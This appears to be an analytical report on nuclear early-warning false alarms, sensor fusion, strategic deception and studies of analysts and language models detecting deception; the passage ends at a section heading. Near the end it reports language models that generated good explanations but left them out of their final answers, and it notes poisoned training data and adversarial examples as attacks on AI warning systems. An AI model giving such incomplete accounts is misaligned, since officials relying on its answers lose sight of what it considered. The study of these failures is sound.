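In peacetime, an operator in the regional warning system has to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report goes out. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one. This saves time when troops most need it, but it also removes a check against mistaken reports, which could do the most harm in those conditions.

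The regional and national systems have separate communication networks, but they share satellites and a control station, so a fault in the shared equipment could affect both. Hayes worries that a regional error could now spread within minutes through a centrally run global system, whereas looser links between commands might once have contained it. As a partial safeguard, STRATCOM's Missile Warning Center checks regional reports and tells users which information it knows to be false.

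Hayes also criticises the instruction's constant demand for "unambiguous" information, and says that designing a system around such information is often misleading "if not delusional". The criticism is fair if officers take "unambiguous" to describe the information they will receive, but the demand is more defensible as a standard for what they may pass to a president. STRATCOM clearly expects some bad reports, because the instruction includes procedures for cancelling a false report, correcting a missile's classification and withdrawing a duplicate.

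### Four false alarms

Most alarms end quickly. In 1979 American officers held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, on top of 1,544 routine ones. Hart and Goldwater count only four events in 1979 and 1980 that went to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. In one, the Soviet Union had launched missiles for training. In another, a radar wrongly reported a spent rocket falling out of orbit as an attack. The other two came from the warning system's own computers, and no sensor had detected anything.

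The first computer error happened on 9 November 1979 at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that assesses attacks on the continent. Software for testing NORAD's computers simulated a large Soviet attack, and the test data reached the live warning displays. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board.

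The sensors exposed the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that satellite data had failed to confirm the attack after six minutes. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO states that every command had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

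In a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published, an official later wrote that the military had made a repeat impossible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning. Seven months later, a different fault caused another alarm.

On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, indicated that submarines had launched two missiles at the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The alarm was false. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

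Officers realised within minutes that the data were false. The numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The satellites and one radar system also sent their data to the command posts without going through NORAD, and those data showed no missiles.

The response continued after the officers had found the error. A duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Such a conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. On 6 June the fault caused a second alarm while NORAD was trying to reproduce the first.

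In the third case, in September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, the system had mistaken unusual sunlight through clouds for missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and knew that the system was largely untested. He treated the alarm as false and did not report an attack.

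On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the aurora, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Further tracking showed the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

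Test software, a faulty chip, sunlight and a research rocket caused the four false alarms, and none was a deception. Dual phenomenology, which means checking one kind of sensor against another, would help more in some of these cases than in others. A radar can rule out sunlight, but a satellite would have confirmed the Norwegian rocket because the rocket was real. A second sensor can establish that something has been launched, but officers still have to work out what it is and where it is going.

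The officers had dealt well with false data on its own, but Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began in the middle of it. That question matters more for deception, because an attacker might try to create such confusion deliberately. This could work even if no one believed the false missiles were real, as long as it made officers slower to believe the real ones.

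GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, judged that the two computer failures could have been prevented. NORAD built a separate site for testing software, changed the format of its line-check messages and added a display of what it was sending to other command posts. But the auditors expected sensors to keep occasionally mistaking harmless objects for missiles, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". GAO testified four years later that the false events had not stopped.

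### How much a second alarm adds

A hypothetical example shows why officers want a second sensor, and when it is less useful than it seems. Suppose the chance of attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000.

In 10 million such days there would be 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. After one alarm, the chance of attack is therefore 990 out of about 11,000, or 9 per cent. Although the sensor is very good, most of its alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

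If a second sensor were equally good and its errors were independent of the first's, 980 of the 1,000 attacks would set off both sensors. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only about ten times. When both give an alarm, the chance of attack is therefore 99 per cent.

Then suppose that on 1 day in 10,000 a shared fault or a deliberate false signal sets off both sensors at once. That adds about 1,000 false double alarms and lowers the chance that a double alarm is a real attack to 49 per cent.

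| Alarms on one day | Days with a real attack | Days without one | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two sensors, shared fault possible | 980 | 1,010 | 49% |
| As above, but each sensor's own false alarms are ten times rarer | 980 | 1,000 | 49% |

Better sensors barely help in the last case, because the shared fault causes nearly all the false double alarms. To make a double alarm more trustworthy, an engineer should look for what the two sensors share, such as a computer, a power supply or a communications line. A shared fault lasts only a day, but during that day it resembles an adversary's control of both sensors, which is more than the half needed to blind a network.

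These figures also depend heavily on the chance of attack before any alarm. If a crisis has raised it to 1 in 100, one alarm implies a 91 per cent chance of attack, and two imply 99 per cent even with the shared fault. This supports an argument by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense. Someone sending false signals can also time them for a crisis, while a fault is no more likely then than on a quiet day.

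Officers can also use the details of an alarm, as Petrov did with the number of missiles. Suppose that 1 per cent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show so few. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, which would reduce the chance of a real attack after one alarm from 9 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. However, an attacker who knew that officers reasoned this way might open with only a few missiles.

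### What early fusion hides

Engineers can combine data from a satellite and a radar in two ways. In late fusion, each sensor's data lead to a separate verdict, and an officer or a program compares the two. In early fusion, a program takes the measurements from both sensors and produces a single verdict. Early fusion is often more accurate because two faint traces, each too weak to trigger an alarm, may add up to strong evidence, but it can also hide which sensor the evidence came from.

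Suppose a program multiplies the likelihood ratios from the two sensors and ignores possible faults. One day the satellite's reading has a ratio of 10,000 and the radar's has a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. On another day each reading has a ratio of 100. The product is 10,000 both times, so if the initial chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, the program reports a 50 per cent chance on both days.

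The second day is much more worrying. Suppose each sensor independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would produce the same reading, and that an attack would always produce it. The satellite's ratio on the first day is then

1 / (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 909

and the chance of attack is about 8 per cent. On the second day each ratio falls only from 100 to about 91, and the chance of attack is about 45 per cent. An officer who sees two separate verdicts can tell these days apart. An officer who sees only "50 per cent" cannot.

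Better software could allow for faults, but its designers would have to guess how often faults occur, and could include only the kinds they had thought of. Both sensors' data also now pass through the fusion program, so if it makes a mistake, the officer won't see either sensor's data in a form that exposes it. The faulty chip in 1980 was also between the sensors and the command posts, and data taken directly from the sensors revealed the error. Strategic Air Command afterwards told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare a warning with the direct sensor data before alerting bomber crews.

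A military could use fused data to track a missile and still require the satellite and the radar to confirm an attack independently. But independent confirmation takes time and discipline. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) warns that operators under pressure may rely on the fused verdict alone if it appears highly certain.

New satellites make the problem harder for the United States too. The American military has certified its main infrared satellites for nuclear warning through a formal process that checks they will work exactly as intended, even under attack. It is now adding many smaller satellites, some of which may contribute to warning without that certification. Hays asks how much weight officers should give their lower-quality data, and how anyone could certify the AI that might combine it.

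### Does China require two kinds of sensor?

The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its own missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead explodes. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, so it could require both to confirm an attack. Richter and Tom conclude that it probably does not require this, in a study that the Jamestown Foundation in Washington published in April 2026.

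Their evidence comes mainly from Chinese military writing. A 2020 textbook on strategy stresses rapid response and hardly mentions false alarms. An earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical papers on AI found that the main worry was missing an attack. Researchers linked to a missile test site in Xinjiang designed a system that combines data from many sensors to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically, and other military researchers have used AI for the same purpose. A Chinese military university also praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

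Richter and Tom think it unlikely that China has an automated retaliation system. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom read this as a sign that China prefers technical solutions over rules that would slow its response.

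They acknowledge that the secrecy of China's system makes it hard to judge with high confidence whether the system requires dual phenomenology. They would change their view if they saw evidence that fused verdicts are only advisory, that separate algorithms assess the data from each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders are discussing false alarms more.

That caution is more persuasive than the claim in the study's opening summary that China "likely lacks" the safeguard. Research papers show what engineers want to build, but military procedures may still require an officer to check each sensor. American planners also want AI to fuse data from many sensors, as Hays describes, yet the United States still requires dual phenomenology. The public knows about that requirement largely because STRATCOM has released its procedures, and China has released nothing comparable. The study provides good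 evidence that Chinese engineers favour fusion, but much weaker evidence about what the Rocket Force would require before a launch.

### Would AI mean fewer false alarms?

American warning satellites used software to recognise missile plumes as early as the 1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. Supporters of more advanced systems make two main arguments.

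One possible benefit of AI is that it would recognise harmless events better. Hays reports that the American military is exploring its use to tell missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight. This ability could well have prevented the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but it is less clear that it would have prevented the others. The test data of 1979 simulated an attack, so a program trained to recognise attacks might have classified the data as a real one. The false numbers of 1980 entered the system after the sensors, and NORAD dealt with them through simple error checks. In 1995 the radar crew mainly needed to know about Norway's notice of the launch.

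The second argument is that faster analysis would leave leaders more time. Messmer thinks this could greatly reduce the risk of escalation by mistake, and Hays suggests it would allow longer discussions among more people. Dismissing the 1979 alarm took six to eight minutes, so there is time to save. AI can only shorten the analysis, since it can't lengthen a missile's flight or bring the missile above a radar's horizon sooner. Leaders gain time only if the military doesn't use the minutes saved to respond faster.

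Critics point first to the shortage of data. Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, and Messmer notes that there is little data from nuclear crises either. A model trained on other crises could misread the signals in a nuclear one. The shortage is less of a problem for detecting missile launches, because a typical quiet shift at the American satellite control base in Colorado involves between six and 20 of them, according to a figure Hayes cites. But a model has no examples that would teach it how a nuclear attack differs from a test, a training exercise or a conventional war. Engineers can fill the gap with simulations, but a model would then learn what its designers expect an attack to look like.

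Rare errors are also very hard to test for. An air force would have to run a new fusion program for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false double alarm to be 95 per cent confident that it will cause one on fewer than 1 day in 10,000. Replaying old recordings is faster, but it tests the program only on conditions that have already occurred. After any major change to the software, the earlier results would be weaker evidence of its reliability.

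AI also gives an adversary new ways to cause an alarm or suppress one. The Federation of American Scientists lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples among the dangers. It also warns about generative models that produce false but confident-sounding statements, though that problem matters more for software that writes summaries for commanders than for a program that classifies infrared signals.

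A person can check the program's output only if they have an independent reason to doubt it. Petrov knew the satellite system was new and could see that the reported attack was strangely small. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so an officer may not know why one has raised an alarm. Messmer points out that American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human oversight. The Federation recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would be more realistic than measuring the software's accuracy alone.

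The case for AI is therefore strongest for interpreting data from a single sensor, where it can learn from thousands of real launches and data from a different sensor can still show that it is wrong, and weakest for a model that would judge the evidence from every sensor and give officers only its conclusion.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment leaves both countries free to use AI in warning systems. According to Richter and Tom, several Chinese analysts favor doing so because they expect AI to improve sensor data, distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

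The United States has said more about how it would use AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use it to speed up human decisions. He promised that people would stay involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" appears to cover warning as well as launch, but the promise does not specify whether those people would see each sensor's evidence separately or only a fused verdict. Congress had already declared, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

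Russia was not a party to the 2024 statement. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if an attack had killed its leaders or cut them off. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to other missiles. The National Security Archive noted in 2012 that only Russian declassification could show how the system had developed since. In 2025 Messmer proposed that the other nuclear-armed states join Xi and Biden's commitment or, if they could not agree on a joint text, issue their own declarations.

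## How well do analysts detect deception, with and without machines?

Analysts who study a foreign government's intentions, unlike missile warning officers, may have months to reach a judgement, but deceivers have still often fooled them. In many of the best-documented cases, the deceiver only had to reinforce what the analysts already believed.

### Deceptions that confirmed existing beliefs

In 1944 German commanders expected the main Allied landing at Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, so the Allied deception plan, Fortitude South, only had to strengthen that belief. This was hardest after 6 June, when Allied divisions were ashore in Normandy. On 9 June Juan Pujol García, a double agent whom the Germans trusted, reported that the Normandy landing was a diversion to draw their reserves away from Calais. His report let the Germans treat the landing, the strongest evidence against their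 view, as support for it, and they kept large forces near Calais for weeks.

The Allies were reading German ciphers, so they could see which false reports the Germans had accepted. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Strategic Deception*, identify such feedback as a key element in successful deception. Under NATO doctrine, which Ryan and Singer summarise, planners should learn what an adversary is inclined to believe, because reinforcing a belief is easier than changing it. They should also make the false story one that the target's own sensors and sources can verify. When analysts confirm a report through a second source, the deceiver may therefore have prepared for that check.

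In 1973 Israeli intelligence held a belief its officers called "the Concept", which Copple describes as an informal checklist. According to the Concept, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. Egyptian doctrine also called for opening a war with a bombing campaign against the enemy's air force. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields and judged that its air force could not be ready before that winter. But Egypt had decided that Israel's air defences were too strong for such a campaign, and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead.

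Egypt's yearly exercises by the canal gave Israeli analysts an innocent explanation for the troops they saw there. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for that year's exercise. Copple writes that this would have been a significant warning at any other time of year.

Repeated alarms also make people reluctant to raise another. Israel had raised its readiness in spring 1973 for an attack that did not come. An analyst who called for mobilisation in October was asking the government to pay for the same precaution twice in a year, on evidence that looked much like that of previous autumns.

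Bruce, in *Countering Foreign Denial and Deception*, quotes the American warning specialist Cynthia Grabo's view that experts may sometimes be as vulnerable to deception as novices. The 1973 case suggests one reason, since only someone who knew Egyptian doctrine would have had reason to find quiet airfields so reassuring.

### A computer that measured the wrong thing

By the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence services were running a worldwide effort to calculate the danger of a surprise attack. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad looked for signs of Western preparations, while a computer model in Moscow compared Soviet and American power. The best public account of the model is a review that the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in 1990 and the government declassified in 2015.

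According to the review, the model used about 40,000 weighted items, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The United States always scored 100. The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had dropped to 45, close to the 40 at which the KGB would have considered the country dangerously inferior.

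The model's designers assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough, and the model could not test that assumption. A weak Soviet economy would lower the score whether or not the United States was planning a war. A falling score therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of an attack, but the designers treated each fall as an increase in danger, an error that a faster computer would not have corrected.

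Moscow had asked the officers abroad to look for signs such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said his colleagues reported alarming information they did not believe, because headquarters had asked for it.

Even truthful officers could have misled Moscow this way. Suppose the lights in a ministry are on late on three nights in ten in peacetime and on eight nights in ten before a war. A complete record would help headquarters tell the two apart. But if officers write only when the lights are on, every report describes lit windows, whether or not war is coming, and headquarters will miss the difference unless it also counts the nights without a report.

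It is unclear how much weight Soviet leaders gave the score, but RYaN shows how a warning system can confirm its makers' fears even when no adversary is trying to deceive it.

### Has surveillance ended surprise?

Governments now have far better sensors than Israel had in 1973, and anyone can buy satellite images. Yet three attacks since 2023 have surprised countries that were already at war or closely watching a known enemy.

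Israel monitored Gaza with cameras, sensors along the border fence and intercepted communications. It had also obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack, which Israeli officers called Jericho Wall, more than a year before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. Copple reports that officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, dismissed the plan as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They thought that Hamas couldn't carry it out and that fear of Israel's response would deter the group anyway.

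The officials had a partial excuse. Armed groups write many plans that they never carry out, so the document alone was weak evidence that an attack was near. It was much more useful as a list of signs to look for. The New York Times later reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 had warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. Such a match is stronger evidence than either the plan alone or an ordinary exercise, but a senior officer still discounted the warning.

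Ukraine's offensive into Russia's Kursk region began on 6 August 2024, and Ukrainian troops captured the town of Sudzha that month. The Guardian later described papers that Ukrainian soldiers said they had taken from abandoned Russian positions, though it could not verify them independently. If the papers are genuine, Russian officers had been warning of an incursion for months and had named Sudzha as a likely target by June. Russian intelligence would then have collected the signals and interpreted them correctly, and the failure would have been that commanders did not strengthen the border enough.

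There was much less to see before the third attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones had travelled across Russia hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which about ten were destroyed. From above, the trucks looked like ordinary freight, so even satellite images of every truck in Russia would have given analysts no reason to single them out. An informant or a roadside inspection might have exposed the operation, but it is not publicly known whether Russian security services received any such warning.

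More surveillance would help most against an attack like the one in June 2025, if it could show what was inside the trucks. It would have been much less help to Israeli officials who already had the plan, or to Russian commanders who already had the warnings. It could even make the evidence easier to misread, as Wohlstetter thought too much material had done before Pearl Harbor.

These cases can't show how often surprise now succeeds, because people remember warning failures better than successes. American and British intelligence did predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Some attackers may also have called off planned attacks because they realised the other side had noticed their preparations.

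### How suspicion can mislead

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, argued that making analysts more alert to deception may make them easier to deceive. *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) used research on how people form and change beliefs to explain why deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already thinks. People revise a belief when they meet evidence they cannot reconcile with it. If they suspect deception, they can dismiss almost any conflicting evidence as a plant. They also trust the evidence as a whole less, so their existing beliefs have more influence on which parts they accept.

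Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 10 per cent chance and then receives ten independent reports. Five point to an attack, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and five point to an exercise, each with a ratio of one half. The reports cancel out, so the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. But if the analyst thinks it careful to dismiss the five alarming reports as plants, and accepts the other five, the estimate falls to about 0.3 per cent. A colleague who started at 90 per cent and dismissed the reassuring reports, also thinking this careful, would end at 99.7 per cent.

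Stalin made this mistake in 1941. He received many accurate warnings of the German invasion, some from Britain, and suspected that the British were trying to draw him into their war. German deception had given him a reassuring story, and his suspicion of Britain helped him keep believing it despite the warnings.

Suspicion of a single source can also last for years. In 1964 the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko defected to the United States. Some CIA officers believed that Moscow had sent him to mislead them, and the agency imprisoned him for more than three years. During that time, officers who suspected him could explain his mistakes as lies and his accurate information as an attempt to win their trust. The CIA later concluded that he was a genuine defector.

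Heuer's argument is strongest when analysts apply suspicion selectively. If the analyst in the example had distrusted all ten reports equally, the estimate would have stayed at 10 per cent. Suspicion is also useful when it prompts a specific check, such as whether a source could have seen what it reported.

### A hypothesis that fits everything

Heuer later designed analysis of competing hypotheses to make analysts compare explanations before settling on one. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the method in eight steps and calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Analysts list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and tentatively prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. They also check how much the result depends on a few crucial pieces of evidence, and decide what future events would change their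 minds.

In the invented table below, analysts are again trying to decide whether a neighbour is preparing an attack.

| Evidence | Ordinary exercise | Undisguised attack | "We are being deceived" | Attack disguised as an exercise | Exercise staged as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops gather at the border | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| The government announces that reservists are going home | fits | against | fits | fits | against |
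| Field hospitals receive blood supplies | against | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| An informant reports an order to attack | against | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Satellites show that half the reservists have left | fits | against | fits | against | against |
| **Items against** | **2** | **2** | **0** | **1** | **2** |

The hypothesis "We are being deceived" wins because no evidence counts against it, but it would have won whatever the analysts had seen. They could interpret reassuring signs as the neighbour hiding an attack, alarming signs as a bluff, and the absence of any sign of deception as skilful deception.

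Bayes' rule penalises a hypothesis this vague, but counting the evidence against it does not. Five signs, each present or absent, can form 32 combinations. A hypothesis that allows all of them equally gives each one a probability of about 3 per cent. A more specific hypothesis that gave each of the five observed signs an independent 80 per cent chance would give this combination a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The evidence is therefore about ten times more probable under the specific hypothesis, although the table might show no evidence against either.

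The last two columns replace the vague suspicion with two specific deceptions. Each would produce different evidence, so evidence can count against either one. A disguised attack now has the fewest items against it, and the analysts can see that the conclusion depends on whether the reservists really left, which they should check next.

Counting items can still give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, a confirmed departure of reservists had a likelihood ratio of about 0.06, low enough to cancel two alarming reports with ratios of 4 each. In the table, it counts the same as a mere announcement. Some versions of the technique let analysts mark evidence as strongly or weakly inconsistent, but provide no rule for choosing between the two.

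In his chapter, Heuer also advises analysts not to reject deception just because they have seen no signs of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few. This advice is sound, but it makes the deception hypothesis even harder to rule out. Analysts can address both of Heuer's concerns by writing down what a particular deception would require the adversary to do and looking for evidence of those actions.

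### Testing the technique on people

Intelligence agencies adopted the analysis of competing hypotheses long before anyone had tested it properly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, report one of the few experiments with working analysts. The fifty analysts came from a British intelligence organisation and had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them a half-day of training and told them to use the technique. The others worked in their own way.

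The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, which had a probability of 46 per cent under Bayes' rule. The largest tribe, the Dengo, was second at 31 per cent.

| What the analysts did | Trained group | Untrained group |
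|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each piece was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Fifteen of the 25 trained analysts checked how sensitive their conclusions were to their assumptions, compared with one in the untrained group. But the trained analysts were not meaningfully more likely to choose the right tribe (36 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of the untrained group). They were also less likely to use the population shares, which the technique does not mention, and nine of them reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table.

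Most of them did not fully follow the method either. It requires relying solely on evidence against each hypothesis, and only five did so. The experiment is therefore a better test of the training than of the technique itself, and a test of the training is more useful to an agency deciding whether to pay for it.

The study had so few people that its results are compatible with the training having raised or lowered the share of correct answers by about 25 percentage points. It provides even less evidence about deception, because the researchers removed it from the task. The captured man had taken a truth serum, and the analysts could assume that everything he said was accurate. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on such a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. Their argument is reasonable, but a table might still help people keep track of hundreds of contradictory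 reports, which a task with 12 reliable facts cannot test.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested a different remedy on the same 50 analysts. They statistically adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100 per cent, and then combined the answers of several analysts. This reduced error by 61 per cent. The method would help less against a deceiver, because if all the analysts have read the same planted report, their average will contain the same mistake.

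Martha Whitesmith's experiment came closer to real intelligence work. Participants judged a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. They were seven people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students at King's College London, according to a reader's notes on Hypothesis (2024), a website for annotating documents. Some used the version of the technique that the Cabinet Office teaches to British analysts. According to the summary in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, the technique reduced neither confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The possibility that someone was being deceptive or dishonest had the most effect on how credible participants judged information to be. People evidently think about deception even without using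 a table to check for it, but the experiment did not measure whether they could detect it.

*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also reports a larger test, in which 227 people judged evidence from sources of varying reliability. Those who used the technique did no better than those who did not. In an older experiment with 24 people, which Dhami and colleagues describe, the technique did reduce confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis. It did not help experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with.

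The notes on Hypothesis list six groups of participants in all the available experiments. Only three of the groups included intelligence analysts, 69 in total. No experiment has shown that the technique makes analysis more accurate overall, and none has tested whether it helps anyone catch an adversary planting evidence.

### Testing the techniques on language models

A language model can follow all eight steps however tedious they are, which might remove one reason for people's poor results. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before the Action* with a benchmark called HypoArena. They used a model to rewrite 988 documents, such as accident reports, accounts of computer failures and scientific papers, without their conclusions. Fifteen language models then had to suggest explanations worth investigating. Another model compared their answers in pairs, judging qualities such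 as how well the evidence supported each explanation. The researchers turned the results into ratings like those used in chess.

Each model worked once without special help and once with 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts, including analysis of competing hypotheses. The effects varied widely. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 rating points, and its share of comparisons won rose from 12 to 21 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost almost 60 points, and its share fell from 72 to 57 per cent.

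Zhong and colleagues found one possible cause in the models' working notes. Some models generated several good explanations but left most of them out of their final answer, a failure the researchers call "candidate compression". In warning, the omitted explanation might be that the adversary is lying. An analyst who read only the final answer would not know that the model had generated it.

The results by field are more encouraging for the techniques than the overall averages. In the three scientific fields, where models had to submit a single hypothesis, the techniques lowered the average rating of 12 of the 15 models. In company finances, computer failures and accidents, models could submit as many hypotheses as they liked, and 11 of the 15 improved with the techniques. These three fields are more like intelligence work, because an investigator starts with a confusing set of facts and has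 to keep several explanations open.

These tests are still far from testing whether models can detect deception. Nobody had arranged the facts of a train crash to mislead investigators. The models also chose which techniques to use, so the results do not show what analysis of competing hypotheses contributed. The judge rated how good the explanations looked, without checking whether they were true. Human experts ranked the models in almost the same order in 1,500 comparisons, but they too were judging quality. Both the judge and the experts could therefore give a high score to a well-argued explanation built on planted evidence.

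### Language models as judges of lies

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested how well language models detect deception. They collected 700 honest and deceptive statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Four models judged each statement under seven theories of deception. One theory holds that liars avoid details that anyone could check, and another that people normally assume others are honest. The models judged each statement twice under each theory, once with only a description of the theory's principles and once with both the description and relevant passages from the scholarly literature.

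The models were right in 54.6 per cent of 39,200 judgements, close to the usual human result and slightly better than guessing. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy. Changing the theory moved accuracy only between 51 and 59 per cent, but the models judged 88 per cent of statements true under the theory that people assume honesty and only 32 per cent under the theory about checkable details.

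Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging texts that contained little evidence, but did not help them find more evidence. A warning much like Heuer's about human analysts therefore applies to models. An agency that tells a model to be suspicious may get more accusations without catching more lies for each honest person it accuses.

If half the statements were lies, the overall figures imply that the models called about 46 per cent of the lies and about 37 per cent of the honest statements deceptive. A verdict of "deceptive" therefore had a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.25. An analyst who put the chance that an informant was lying at 10 per cent should raise that estimate only to about 12 per cent after such a verdict.

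Some models and settings do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models, and also the most likely to judge a statement truthful. Markowitz and Levine cite an earlier study in which models reached nearly 80 per cent accuracy on court testimony and improved when shown labelled examples. Two of the four models in the new experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3, were already old by 2026. Stronger models may extract more information from the same words, but a short opinion about a friend may not contain enough to show whether it is sincere.

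The models in the experiment also had no outside evidence or confessions to work with, and Levine's research suggests that people catch most lies through one or the other. An intelligence analyst can normally compare an informant's report with satellite pictures, intercepted messages and the informant's past record. A model with access to those sources might do much better than one that reads only a hotel review, but this experiment cannot show how much better. Even a perfect judge of sincerity would miss many military deceptions, because an honest informant fooled by a decoy missile launcher will sincerely report a real one.

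## Does machine analysis reduce or multiply competing interpretations?

A language model can analyse the same evidence repeatedly at little expense. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each complete data analysis by an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs its own code, cost about $1.68 and took roughly 15 minutes. At that price, an intelligence agency could put one question to a hundred agents for less than $200.

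What the agency would learn depends on how many different interpretations the agents returned, how much those interpretations differed, and how many independent judgments lay behind them. Suppose 60 of the hundred agents conclude that a neighbour is holding an exercise, and 40 that it is preparing an attack. There are only two interpretations, but they differ greatly. If all 60 relied on an announcement that reservists were going home, and all 40 relied on the same informant, the agency has only two independent judgments, and another hundred agents would only repeat them.

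In experiments, AI agents have often increased the number of competing conclusions while using a narrower range of methods than people do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from economics, social science and exam questions, where nobody had planted false data, so applying it to early warning is an inference.

### Opposite answers from the same data

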